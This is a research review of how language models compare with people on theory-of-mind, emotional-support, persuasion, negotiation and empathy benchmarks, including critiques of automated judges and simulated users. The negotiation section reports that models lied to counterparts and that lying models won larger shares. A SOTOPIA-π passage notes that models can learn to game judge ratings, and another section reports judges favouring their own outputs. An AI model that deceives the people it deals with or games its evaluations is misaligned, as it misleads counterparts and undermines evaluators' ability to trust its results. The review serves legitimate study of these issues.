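Meta's Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves, yet its regret was 0.97 per round, about what it would have been if it had picked moves at random. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Mixtral, the best of the language models at choosing moves, predicted 96.7% of its opponent's moves and still had a regret of 0.54. A simple program that learned by trial and error which moves paid off had a regret of 0.08.

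These are old open models, and current ones may play better. The more lasting part of the paper is its argument about tests. Psychologists take for granted that a person who correctly predicts someone's behavior will use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues say this assumption fails for language models, so a test that is informative about a person may be a poor guide to how a model will act. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), now includes this distinction between predicting behavior and using the prediction.

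But do people always act on what they know? There is good evidence that they don't.

### Knowing what someone else can see

In the Director Task, a person follows instructions from a "director" who cannot see all the objects. Suppose there are three blocks and a screen hides the largest from the director. If the director says "move the largest block", the person should move the medium one, since it is the largest the director can see. Choosing the hidden block is called an egocentric error.

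Adults often make this error, even though they can say what the director sees. Psychologists can measure the gap as the share of questions about the director's view that people answer correctly, minus the share of instructions they follow correctly. In two published studies, the gap was about 0.44 for adults. With a gap of 0.44, an adult who answered every question correctly would still pick the wrong object 44% of the time. One of the studies also tested children and found a gap of 0.72 at ages seven to nine, falling to 0.59 in the mid-teens.

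So people also have a gap between knowing and doing, and Riemer and colleagues' contrast between consistent humans and inconsistent models is too sharp. The remaining question is how large the gap is in each. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the Director Task to nine models that can process images. Each model saw 12 scenes, with three separate prompts for each scene. It had to identify which blocks the director could see in one prompt, choose which block to move in another, and do both in that order in the third.

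| Model | Director's view, out of 12 | Block to move, out of 12 | Block to move, after stating the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

When the models chose a block without written reasoning, they made the egocentric error 78% of the time. The researchers retested seven of the models in scenes where the block that looked largest or smallest to the model was also the right choice. All seven got at least 11 out of 12 right, so an inability to see the blocks or understand "largest" doesn't explain the errors.

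Stating the director's view first eliminated some models' errors but did not help others. The benefit could also shrink when the scene changed. With a fourth block in the scene, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 10 correct answers to 5, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 12.

No new human participants took this version, and the human figures come from older experiments with different materials, so the comparison is rough. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' average gap, 0.59, is larger than that of adults and matches that of teenagers. But the gap is a poor way to rank individual models, because a model that fails both questions can also have a small gap. Kimi K2.6 moved the wrong block every time, and its gap of 0.42 is almost exactly the adult figure. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes, but its gap of zero is further from the adult figure than Kimi's.

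### Reading intentions into triangles

The same nine models also took the animated triangles task, in which people watch short silent films of two triangles and describe what happens. In some films the triangles drift at random, in others one chases the other, and in a third set one seems to coax, mock or trick the other. Most adults describe this last set in terms of thoughts and intentions. Raters score each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributes to the triangles and from 0 to 3 for how well it fits the film.

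On the films that suggest coaxing or trickery, the nine models averaged 2.3 for intention and 0.9 for fit. In an earlier study, typical adults averaged 4.3 and 1.7, and autistic adults averaged 2.9 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues plotted each pair of scores as a point on a plane and measured the straight-line distances between points. The models' average was 2.13 from that of typical adults and 0.73 from that of autistic adults, and all nine models were closer to the autistic group.

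The abstract correctly reports that no model is nearest to typical adults on both tasks, but this follows from the triangles task alone, because no model was nearest to typical adults on it. The researchers say that the human groups are reference points and that the results don't diagnose anything in a model.

I have more doubts about the triangles task than about the Director Task. The human participants watched films, while the models got a single image of 16 frames in a grid. When the researchers reversed the order of the frames for four of the models, the scores barely changed, so those models were probably not following the movement. People might also struggle to see one triangle coaxing another in a grid of stills, but nobody has tested them on that version. Three language models scored the models' descriptions, whereas human raters had scored the people's.

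The study didn't test whether written reasoning helps with the triangles, but numbering the frames helped somewhat. With numbers, five of the nine models, up from none without them, correctly attributed the most intention to the coaxing films, less to the chases and the least to the random drifting.

Images don't necessarily cause models trouble. In the probability version of the false-belief task in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, GPT-5 showed the same pattern whether it got the story as text or as images. GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers to the images. Even with text, it sometimes put all its probability on whichever container now stood in the old spot, as though people remember where a container was but not which container it was.

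### Making someone believe something

The best comparison with people in this group of studies comes from a task in which the test-taker has to give a character a false belief, rather than read about a character who already has one, as in the Sally story. For *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) built a small simulated world of rooms, objects and characters. The test-taker gets a list of goals for where things should be and what characters should believe. In one example, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria, thinking that a laptop is still in the break room when it is at reception.

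Characters go where they are told and believe only what they have observed, so the solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop. Harder tasks combine up to three such sets of goals, or involve beliefs about beliefs.

Six models and 40 people recruited online attempted 600 of these tasks, with each person doing 15. For the models only, the researchers also wrote a question-and-answer version of every task. It told a story in which the goals had come true and asked about each belief and location, and a model passed if it got every answer right. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

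| Test-taker | Answered every question | Brought about every goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | not tested | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the gap that Riemer and colleagues warned about. They could say what the characters in a story believed but often could not bring about those beliefs. Some of the difference must come from planning, since a test-taker can answer questions one at a time but has to satisfy all the goals at once.

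GPT-5 had no such gap. It succeeded at acting but failed the questions on 74 tasks, and did the reverse on 62. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that training models to act as agents may have made tasks in that format easier for them. On the questions alone, GPT-5 would have ranked below three models that it easily beat at acting.

The 40 participants were a reasonable but undemanding baseline. They had passed two practice tasks, earned about £9 an hour and had one attempt at each task. They used a drag-and-drop display, while the models used text commands. The researchers added the display after people did unexpectedly badly on a text version in a pilot, so GPT-5's lead would probably have been larger if people had used text too.

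Slater and colleagues also report that people performed more consistently than the models across the five settings, which included a hospital and a wedding reception. I put little weight on this because GPT-5's success rate on false-belief tasks had a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points across settings. With 88 of those tasks per setting, chance could produce about that much variation.

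The researchers allowed every model the same amount of reasoning at each step and didn't test any model without it, so the results can't show how much the reasoning contributed to performance.

### Coordinating without talking

The characters in Slater and colleagues' world are passive, whereas in a coordination game the other player is also trying to work out what you will do. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

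Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of the same model play such a game. Say one copy has the role of a tailor and the other of a surgeon. Both see the words *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*, and they win if they choose the same one. The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both know each other's profession, they should choose *stitches*, which fits both.
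- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, the surgeon can only go by their own profession. The tailor should see this coming, and both should choose *scalpel*.
- If neither knows the other's profession, the researchers expect both to choose *bicycle*, the word that has nothing to do with either.

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other models, which were smaller, did so in only 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. That is still better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick a particular word one time in 16. The usual mistake was that the better-informed player did not account for what the other player didn't know.

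When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. With that prompt, most models succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. Asking for reasoning reduced lucky matches on the wrong word, but it increased expected matches only in the most capable models. Weaker models often reasoned from false premises, such as that the other player knew something the prompt had said they didn't. In other games, a model tracked what both players knew but still chose badly.

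People have not yet played this game, which matters most for the last situation. The researchers worked out the expected answer, *bicycle*, from theory, and it is a sensible one. But a tailor who sees *scalpel* and *stitches* on the list might well guess that the other player is a surgeon. Until pairs of people have tried it, a low score there could mean either that the models reason poorly or that the expected answer is not the natural one. Only one large frontier model was tested, so the results are better evidence about small models than about the best ones.

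### Recognizing a feeling and responding to it

The gap between knowing and doing also appears in emotional tasks. For *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, researchers wrote 480 items in Chinese and English. Some had correct answers and tested whether a model could recognize an emotion, predict one, or judge how serious a crisis was. Others required a conversation. Evaluators compared the models' replies in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

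GPT-5 came second of the nine models on the items with correct answers, in both languages. In conversation it came last in Chinese and eighth in English. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 placed seventh and sixth on the items with correct answers, but second and first in conversation. When evaluators preferred one of the two in English, they chose GPT-5 1.4% of the time.

One scenario helps explain the low rating. A woman prepares a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao put into words the hurt she had only implied. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

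That reply is a poor way to comfort someone, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5 misread her. GPT-5 ranked eighth overall, but the ratings for separate skills support a narrower criticism. In English, it came last for natural expression and for matching the user's emotion, but second for helping the user regulate that emotion.

Every model had trouble identifying hidden emotions. The best score was 58% in Chinese and 38% in English. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models' answer was that the colleague felt aggrieved, while the answer key had dissatisfied or averse, though I can see a case for either.

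The rankings compare models only with each other, so they can't show whether people would do better. They also give no sign that reasoning brings models closer to human performance. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 both reason before answering, but in English conversation DeepSeek R1 ranked second and GPT-5 eighth.

### Does better theory of mind help users?

*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether improving a model's theory of mind makes its conversations better, using GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The study used two kinds of prompt, one that has the model look ahead and reflect and one that has it take the other person's perspective. It also used two kinds of further training, though only one of these was possible with GPT-4o. All the techniques had raised scores on existing theory-of-mind tests.

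None of them significantly improved results in simulated conversations about math, physics, coding or editing. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's best version answered 83.4% of questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the original. In simulated counseling, the two prompts raised GPT-4o's overall score slightly, from 7.37 to 7.58. The further training made Llama significantly worse on some measures, including ethics.

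Then 100 people talked to four versions of GPT-4o about a problem of their own choosing, such as academic pressure, and ranked the replies without knowing which version had written them. If people had no preference, the average rank would be 2.5. The original averaged 2.53 and the best alternative 2.43, a difference well within chance. None of the participants wrote replies for comparison.

This is fairly good evidence that these particular techniques don't help users much, but weaker evidence about theory of mind in general. The gains may have been specific to the tests. Or, as the researchers suggest, GPT-4o may already have understood people well enough for these conversations, and its weaknesses lay elsewhere.

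### What an uneven profile says about understanding

Kosinski posed a dilemma: either the standard tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists may need to discard the tests. Ullman replied that a test can be valid for people and still be weak evidence about a machine. When a child passes a false-belief test, we already have good reason to think that children reason about beliefs in roughly the way we do. With a language model, we are still trying to find out how it reached the answer.

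I think this is right, but it also applies to failures. An adult who picks the wrong block in the Director Task understands that other people see different things but didn't use that knowledge in time. A model that picks the wrong block might also have failed to use this knowledge in time, or might lack it, and we can't tell which from the wrong answer alone.

Seeing which changes to a task restore the right answer helps to interpret a failure. Many people can't work out 213 × 261 in their heads but can with a pencil, so their failure without one doesn't show that they can't multiply. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct when it had to state the director's view first, so it could evidently use that view. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0, so the case that it can act on another person's perspective is much weaker, even though the two models scored the same on the original task.

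An uneven profile therefore suggests that social understanding in models shouldn't be treated as a single quantity. It is poor evidence that a model understands nothing about people. GPT-5 beat people at giving characters false beliefs, scored zero on the flower story, and came near the bottom in emotional conversation. Nobody could have predicted the last two results from the first. None of these experiments can settle whether a model's successes come from anything like human reasoning, and Slater and colleagues say so about their own.

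A more practical concern for chatbot users is that models often have to be asked the right question first. A researcher can ask a model to list what the director sees before it chooses a block, but a person upset about an argument with a friend is unlikely to begin by asking it to list what the friend knew.

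## Benchmarks built on conversations and automated judges

Many researchers now test the replies an upset person would get from a chatbot. They take a conversation from an existing collection, or have models role-play one, and ask models and sometimes people to continue it. People may then choose the reply they prefer, or a rater may score each reply against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Another language model may do either job as an automated judge.

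Automated judges make it affordable to test dozens of models on thousands of conversations. People cost much more, so these comparisons often include very few of them.

### HEART and emotional support

*HEART* (2026) compares how well people and language models continue the same emotional-support conversations. The researchers used a public collection of about 1,300 conversations in which one online worker described a stressful situation and another, after brief training, tried to help. They picked 280 moments when the person seeking help revealed distress or asked what to do. They also had a language model rewrite 20 conversations to make the person seeking help hostile.

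Twelve people, some of them clinicians, wrote replies of one to three sentences, with three people answering each conversation. Sixteen models answered the same conversations. The models' prompt included an instruction to acknowledge feelings, which the paper doesn't list among the human writers' instructions. This may have helped the models a little, because the benchmark scores replies partly on whether they acknowledge feelings.

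Human raters compared two replies at a time without knowing who had written them, and chose the more natural and empathic one. They had no rubric. Automated judges from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families compared the replies on five dimensions:

- **Human alignment:** does it sound like something a thoughtful person would say?
- **Empathic responsiveness:** does it acknowledge and accept the seeker's feelings?
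- **Attunement:** does it pick up the details of this particular conversation?
- **Resonance:** does it move things forward, for example with a useful question?
- **Task-following:** does it stay within a supporter's role and address what the seeker wants?

Human raters who compared a model's reply with a person's preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, raters preferred the model's reply about 57% of the time. This modest lead combines results from strong and weak models.

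How the models compare with humans on the leaderboard depends heavily on which human replies are used. Eight models, led by GPT-5, rank above the entry labelled "best human", and eight rank below it, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Like the "best" human score in *SEER*, that entry is a composite. It takes the top-scoring reply out of three for each conversation. The replies that the original online supporters wrote came last, behind every model.

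The second-place model, Polaris 4.0, belongs to Hippocratic AI, where the lead authors work. The blinding protects against favoritism by the raters, but the researchers chose the conversations, the rubric and the competitors, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of human raters, giving 15 in one place and eight in another.

Human supporters used a wider range of strategies than the models, which relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement. When the person seeking support was hostile, human supporters more often pointed out the tension or set a boundary, and the leading models did only as well as they did. Twenty conversations are too few for a firm conclusion, but steady warmth may work less well on someone who is angry at being comforted.

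### What 79% agreement means

The automated judges in *HEART* agreed with human raters on 78.7% of 1,125 comparisons, about as often as human raters agreed with one another (79.5%). The disagreement among people suggests that some pairs have no right answer, so the judges' disagreements with human raters should not all be counted as mistakes.

The two percentages may not be equivalent. The paper's methods section defines agreement with humans as matching the majority of raters, which is easier than matching one rater because a majority evens out individual quirks. Suppose 79.5% is how often two raters agree. One extra person would then match a majority of five between about 80% and 87% of the time. The lower figure applies if all the disagreement comes from pairs that are toss-ups, and the higher one if it is spread evenly across all pairs. On this reading, the automated judges are slightly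 or moderately worse than one more human rater.

The judges agreed with people less often than average on pairs that divided the human raters (61.3%, not far above chance). When they disagreed with people, they tended to favor warm replies that would have suited almost any conversation. The three judges also agreed with each other more often (85.9%) than with people, so they don't provide three independent opinions.

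Raw agreement can be much more misleading than this when one answer dominates. Suppose two judges each compare an AI reply with a human reply to 100 messages:

| | Judge 2 prefers the AI | Judge 2 prefers the human |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 prefers the AI | 78 | 10 |
| Judge 1 prefers the human | 10 | 2 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each of them picks the AI reply 88% of the time, so they would often agree even if they chose without reading. They would both pick the AI in 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of cases and both pick the human in 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%, which makes 78.9% before rounding. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

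κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both judges had picked the AI half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

Shuffling the order of the replies is otherwise good practice, but it can hide the problem. If the researchers record each choice as "first reply" or "second reply", neither answer dominates, and the two judges above get a kappa of about 0.60 even though they share little besides a preference for AI text. This is less of a worry in *HEART*, where human raters' choices were split fairly evenly between model and human replies. Their agreement was 0.67 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

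### PerSo and the comment that changed a mind

On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, took 200 of these posts, each with one comment that earned a delta and one that the poster answered without awarding one.

In the behavioral task, the test-taker reads the post and both comments and decides which comment succeeded. The test-taker doesn't write an argument, so unlike live contests, this task tests judgment about persuasion rather than persuasion itself. In the three cognitive tasks, the test-taker chooses from four options to predict the belief, emotion or intention that the poster will express next.

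| Task | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which comment succeeded | 76% (Qwen-3.5-397B) | 75% | 60% |
| Belief | 83% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 85% | 70% |
| Emotion | 59% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 65% | 60% |
| Intention | 80.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 85% | 72.5% |

The best model scored slightly higher than the best person on the behavioral task, and the best person scored higher on all three cognitive tasks. However, only three people took part, all computer science students, and each judged just 20 pairs of comments. The best human score on the behavioral task was 75%, or 15 out of 20, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 53% to 89%. One more correct answer would have put that student ahead of every model. A different student had the best human score on all three cognitive tasks.

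A further problem is that the successful comments were 56% longer on average. Always choosing the longer comment scores 65.5%, which beats the human average and four of the 15 model set-ups. When Zamani and colleagues removed the pairs in which the successful comment was about five or more times as long as the other, the best model fell from 76% to 71%. The best models therefore seem to use more than length, but they beat the length rule by much less than they beat guessing.

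The emotion scores also need care, because readers often disagree about what a poster felt. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and the answer key from the posters' actual replies. When the three students later read those replies, any two of them chose the same emotion only 70% to 75% of the time, so nobody can be expected to score close to 100% without seeing the replies. The kappa for the students' answers was still about 0.62, because people choosing among four fairly evenly used options would rarely agree by chance.

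### Role-play with private goals

Choosing a good reply is easier than handling a whole conversation. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has two players act out a scene, each with a character and a private goal. In one scene, a buyer wants to pay $80 for an antique chair and the seller wants $90. The players can speak, gesture, act or leave, for up to 20 turns. A judge scores each player on seven dimensions: achieving the goal, being believable, gaining knowledge, keeping secrets, maintaining the relationship, following social rules, and benefiting financially.

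People played only the 20 hardest tasks, without knowing whether their partner was human. When paired with people, GPT-4 averaged 4.85 out of 10 for achieving its goal. People averaged 5.95 when paired with GPT-4 and 6.15 when paired with each other. GPT-4 also used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people. As a buyer with a target price of $454, it sometimes opened by offering $454, so any higher offer would exceed its target. A person in the same role opened at $400.

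The researchers had picked those 20 tasks because GPT-4 found them hard, which biased the comparison against it. GPT-4 also judged the performances. Its goal scores correlated well with human raters' scores, at 0.71 for models' performances and 0.78 for people's. For believability, the correlation was only 0.45 for models and 0.27 for people. The human raters confirmed the general pattern of results.

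Later studies provide little evidence on how current models compare with people on these tasks. In *Social World Models* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 for goals on the hard tasks, which appears to match the human level, but its partner was GPT-4o, and a different partner can change the score a great deal. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) linked many scenes together and found that models' goal scores declined over time while people's stayed high.

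*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) also used GPT-4's ratings to train models. The risk is that a model learns to get high ratings without interacting better. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that checks what the players agreed to. In one scene, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch, and only she knows whether she can attend. If she can, she needs Leo to review her slides, and if she can't, she needs him to present. An offer to take over would sound kind either way, but it is right only if she can't attend.

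Afterwards, each player writes down the plan separately. A program checks that the two records match and fit both players' private circumstances, and an automated judge checks that the conversation supports them. Across 13 models, 36% of the conversations that had scored at least 8 out of 10 for achieving the goal failed these checks. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 versus 9.54) but succeeded in 52% of tasks, compared with 82.5% for Gemini and 81% for GPT-6 Astra.

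Every model played with the same small partner, Qwen3-8B, which probably caused some of the failures. No people played, so there is no human score to compare with the 82.5%. But the results are strong evidence that a pleasant, apparently successful conversation can end in a bad plan. Human raters who read only the transcript could mistake such a conversation for a success, so a judge that agrees with them may be making the same mistake.

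### Bargaining with real people

Negotiation is useful for benchmarks because researchers can count what each side gains. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $400,000 for a property and a buyer will pay no more than $500,000. Any price in between gives them a combined gain of $100,000, which negotiation teachers call the pie. At $440,000, the seller gets 40% of the pie and the buyer gets 60%.

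In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at an elite American business school negotiated the price of a property with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. Across 68 negotiations, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie on average and the students took 39.7%, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. But the students were always the sellers and GPT-5 was always the buyer, and no students bargained with each other over this property, so GPT-5 may have done better simply because buyers had the easier role.

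The second contest was a negotiation over a job offer with several terms, so both sides could gain by trading a point they cared little about for one they valued. The researchers assigned the roles at random. In 40 negotiations, the students took 53.8% and GPT-5 46.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The students had just been coached in this kind of bargaining, and GPT-5 had extra software to track the negotiation and plan its moves, so it is hard to say why GPT-5 lost its lead. Together, the two results don't support a general claim that GPT-5 out-negotiates trained people.

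Zhu and colleagues also measured how much total value each pair created in a similar job negotiation. Pairs of students reached 87% of the maximum on average. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80%. A copy of the same model is an unusually predictable partner, so these scores may not carry over to negotiations with people.

Winning a large share of the value in a negotiation is also an incomplete measure of social skill. When models negotiated with other models, an automated judge put the rate of lying at about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11% for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to win a larger share, and so did models with worse reputation scores. A single deal has no later negotiation in which a bad reputation could hurt them.

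People and language models can also behave differently yet reach similar totals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people made concessions out of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers.

People can also have a model bargain for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played trading games in groups of three, with a different form of AI help in each game. 44% preferred the AI as an adviser and 19% as a delegate that acted for them, but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. The AI's proposals created more joint value than people's own in every version, but people who could edit or ignore the advice tended to return to their usual trades.

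### Judges that favor their own family

Automated judges are biased toward longer answers, answers in a certain position, and their own writing, according to *Beyond the Surface* (2025). Researchers can shuffle the order of answers and limit their length, as *HEART* did, but self-preference is harder to remove.

Self-preference is also hard to measure, because a judge may prefer its own answers when they are better. If a judge gives its own replies 8.2 on average and a rival's 7.6, but careful human raters give the same replies 8.0 and 7.6, then only 0.2 of the 0.6-point gap is bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for quality in this way and still found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two weaker Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. *UDA* (2025) reports a similarly wide range on one benchmark, from judges that underrated their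 own answers by 38% to one that overrated them by 90%.

The bias can extend to models related to the judge. *Play Favorites* tested whether judges preferred other models from the same developer and found no such preference in the Llama and Mistral judges, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found one elsewhere. It also cites evidence that judges favor models that behave like them, regardless of developer. *HEART* barred judges from scoring models in their own family, which addresses the most direct form of the bias. Judges may still share a preference for the kind of prose language models generally produce, which matters most when a model's reply is compared with a person's.

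### Simulated users are too easy

Many benchmarks also use a language model to play the person the tested model talks to. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this by having 451 people take the place of the simulated customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. GPT-5.2, the customer-service model throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

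The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than people, gave more information up front and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Training a model only on such customers gives it few examples of terse messages like "need help w return" or of customers who get annoyed.

Automated raters were also too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the service as more human-like than its users did and overestimated how willing they would be to use it again. Similarly, in the counseling study by Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o's gains in simulation did not carry over to real users.

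Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that tests with simulated shoppers overstated a model's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The tested model's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

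These were customer-service tasks, and nobody has shown that the gap is the same size in emotional support or negotiation. It could well be larger there, since a grieving or suspicious person can be difficult in more ways than a customer making a return. Checking outcomes with a program doesn't solve the problem by itself either. In the customer-service study, people judged 71% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures to be successful. The researchers suggest using simulations for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the models still rank in the same order.

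## Blind ratings of empathy in written replies

Researchers can avoid both simulated users and automated judges by asking people to judge replies to messages that real people wrote. They usually take a message from someone who is worried or upset, collect one reply from a person and one from a language model, and remove anything that shows which is which. Third-party raters then score each reply for empathy.

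Suppose a man writes to his clinic on a Friday evening about a scan result in his online record that he doesn't understand. His doctor replies that the finding is benign and needs no follow-up. A chatbot replies that it must have been frightening to read the result with the whole weekend ahead, explains what the finding usually means, and suggests questions for his next appointment. A rater who doesn't know who wrote each reply gives the doctor 2 out of 5 and the chatbot 5. This is a fair comparison of the two texts, but the rater wasn't the patient, who may have wanted only to know that the finding was benign.

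In 2023, Ayers and colleagues ran a study whose design later studies followed. They took health questions from a Reddit forum where physicians volunteer answers, had ChatGPT answer the same questions, and asked health professionals to rate both sets of replies without knowing who wrote them. According to Howcroft and colleagues, the raters judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

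### Chatbots against health professionals

Howcroft and colleagues' review covers that study and 14 others, all from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of the 15, raters gave at least one chatbot significantly higher empathy scores than they gave the professionals. Both exceptions involved dermatologists.

The reviewers combined results from thirteen studies. The pooled standardized mean difference was 0.87 in ChatGPT's favor (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which corresponds to the 73% chance of a higher rating mentioned earlier. They left out one of the two dermatology studies because it lacked the necessary figures.

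The average combines very different results. These are seven of the 13, with each SMD converted to a probability in the same way:

| What the messages were about | Model | SMD | Chance that the AI reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a hospital | GPT-4 | 2.08 | 93% |
| Health questions on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
| Blood test results | GPT-4 | 1.44 | 85% |
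| Mental health | GPT-4 | 0.97 | 75% |
| Internal medicine | GPT-4 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Multiple sclerosis | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Dermatology | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 | 24% |

Reviewers describe such disagreement with I², the share of the variation among results that sampling error can't explain. Here it was 97%, so very little of the variation is due to chance. But I² doesn't measure how much the results vary, and a set of very large studies could have an I² near 100% even if their results differed only slightly.

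A prediction interval is more informative, because it estimates where the true effect in a new study of the same kind would probably fall:

pooled SMD ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true effects across studies, SE is the standard error of the pooled SMD, and t depends on the number of studies. For the nine GPT-4 studies, the pooled SMD was 1.03, τ² was 0.19, SE was about 0.16 and t was 2.36, which gives an interval from −0.07 to 2.13. In a new setting, GPT-4's chance of getting the higher rating could plausibly be from 48% to 93%. The 73% describes the average study, so it is a poor forecast for any particular clinic.

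The source of the messages may account for some of the spread. The unweighted mean SMD is 1.31 in the five pooled studies that used questions from public forums and 0.60 in the seven that used private emails or message logs. The most realistic comparisons are the two studies in the table in which professionals answered their own patients. AI had a modest lead in the internal medicine study (SMD 0.48) and clearly lost in the dermatology study (SMD −0.99). Two studies are too few to establish a rule, though, and the dermatology study used the older GPT-3.5.

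The measurement was also weak. Fourteen of the 15 studies did not use a validated empathy scale, and most of those asked raters a single question. The multiple sclerosis study, which did use one, found the smallest lead for AI, but it covered just four patient emails. All the raters were observers, though some were patients with the relevant condition. Howcroft and colleagues judged six studies to be at serious risk of bias and nine at moderate risk. One reason was reliance on Reddit, where people may post because they can't get timely care. Another was that in some studies an expert checked the AI's replies and blocked unsafe ones before anyone rated them.

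The pooled studies tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A few studies in the wider review included other models, and not all of them scored higher than the humans. On questions about autism, GPT-4 scored higher than physicians, while Baidu's ERNIE Bot scored slightly lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

The chatbots may also have been trained on some of the forum posts. Howcroft and colleagues think this made little difference, partly because the human replies to those posts scored poorly, so copying them would not have helped. They also warn that an empathic reply can contain bad medical advice, which an empathy rating would not detect.

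### Messages from outside the clinic

Replies to medical questions need to be correct and quick as well as kind. Other researchers have compared short replies whose main purpose is comfort. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, and colleagues reviewed this work in *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026) and in a separate statistical paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*. All 19 effects they combined favored AI. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, give the pooled estimate as a Hedges' g of 0.54, which is d with a small correction for sample size. Shi and colleagues cite almost the same figure, a d of 0.55. An effect of this size means that a random AI reply has about a 65% chance of being rated higher than a random human one.

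AI leads more consistently here than in the medical review, but by a smaller margin. The two averages come from different raters and scales, so the difference in margin deserves only moderate weight.

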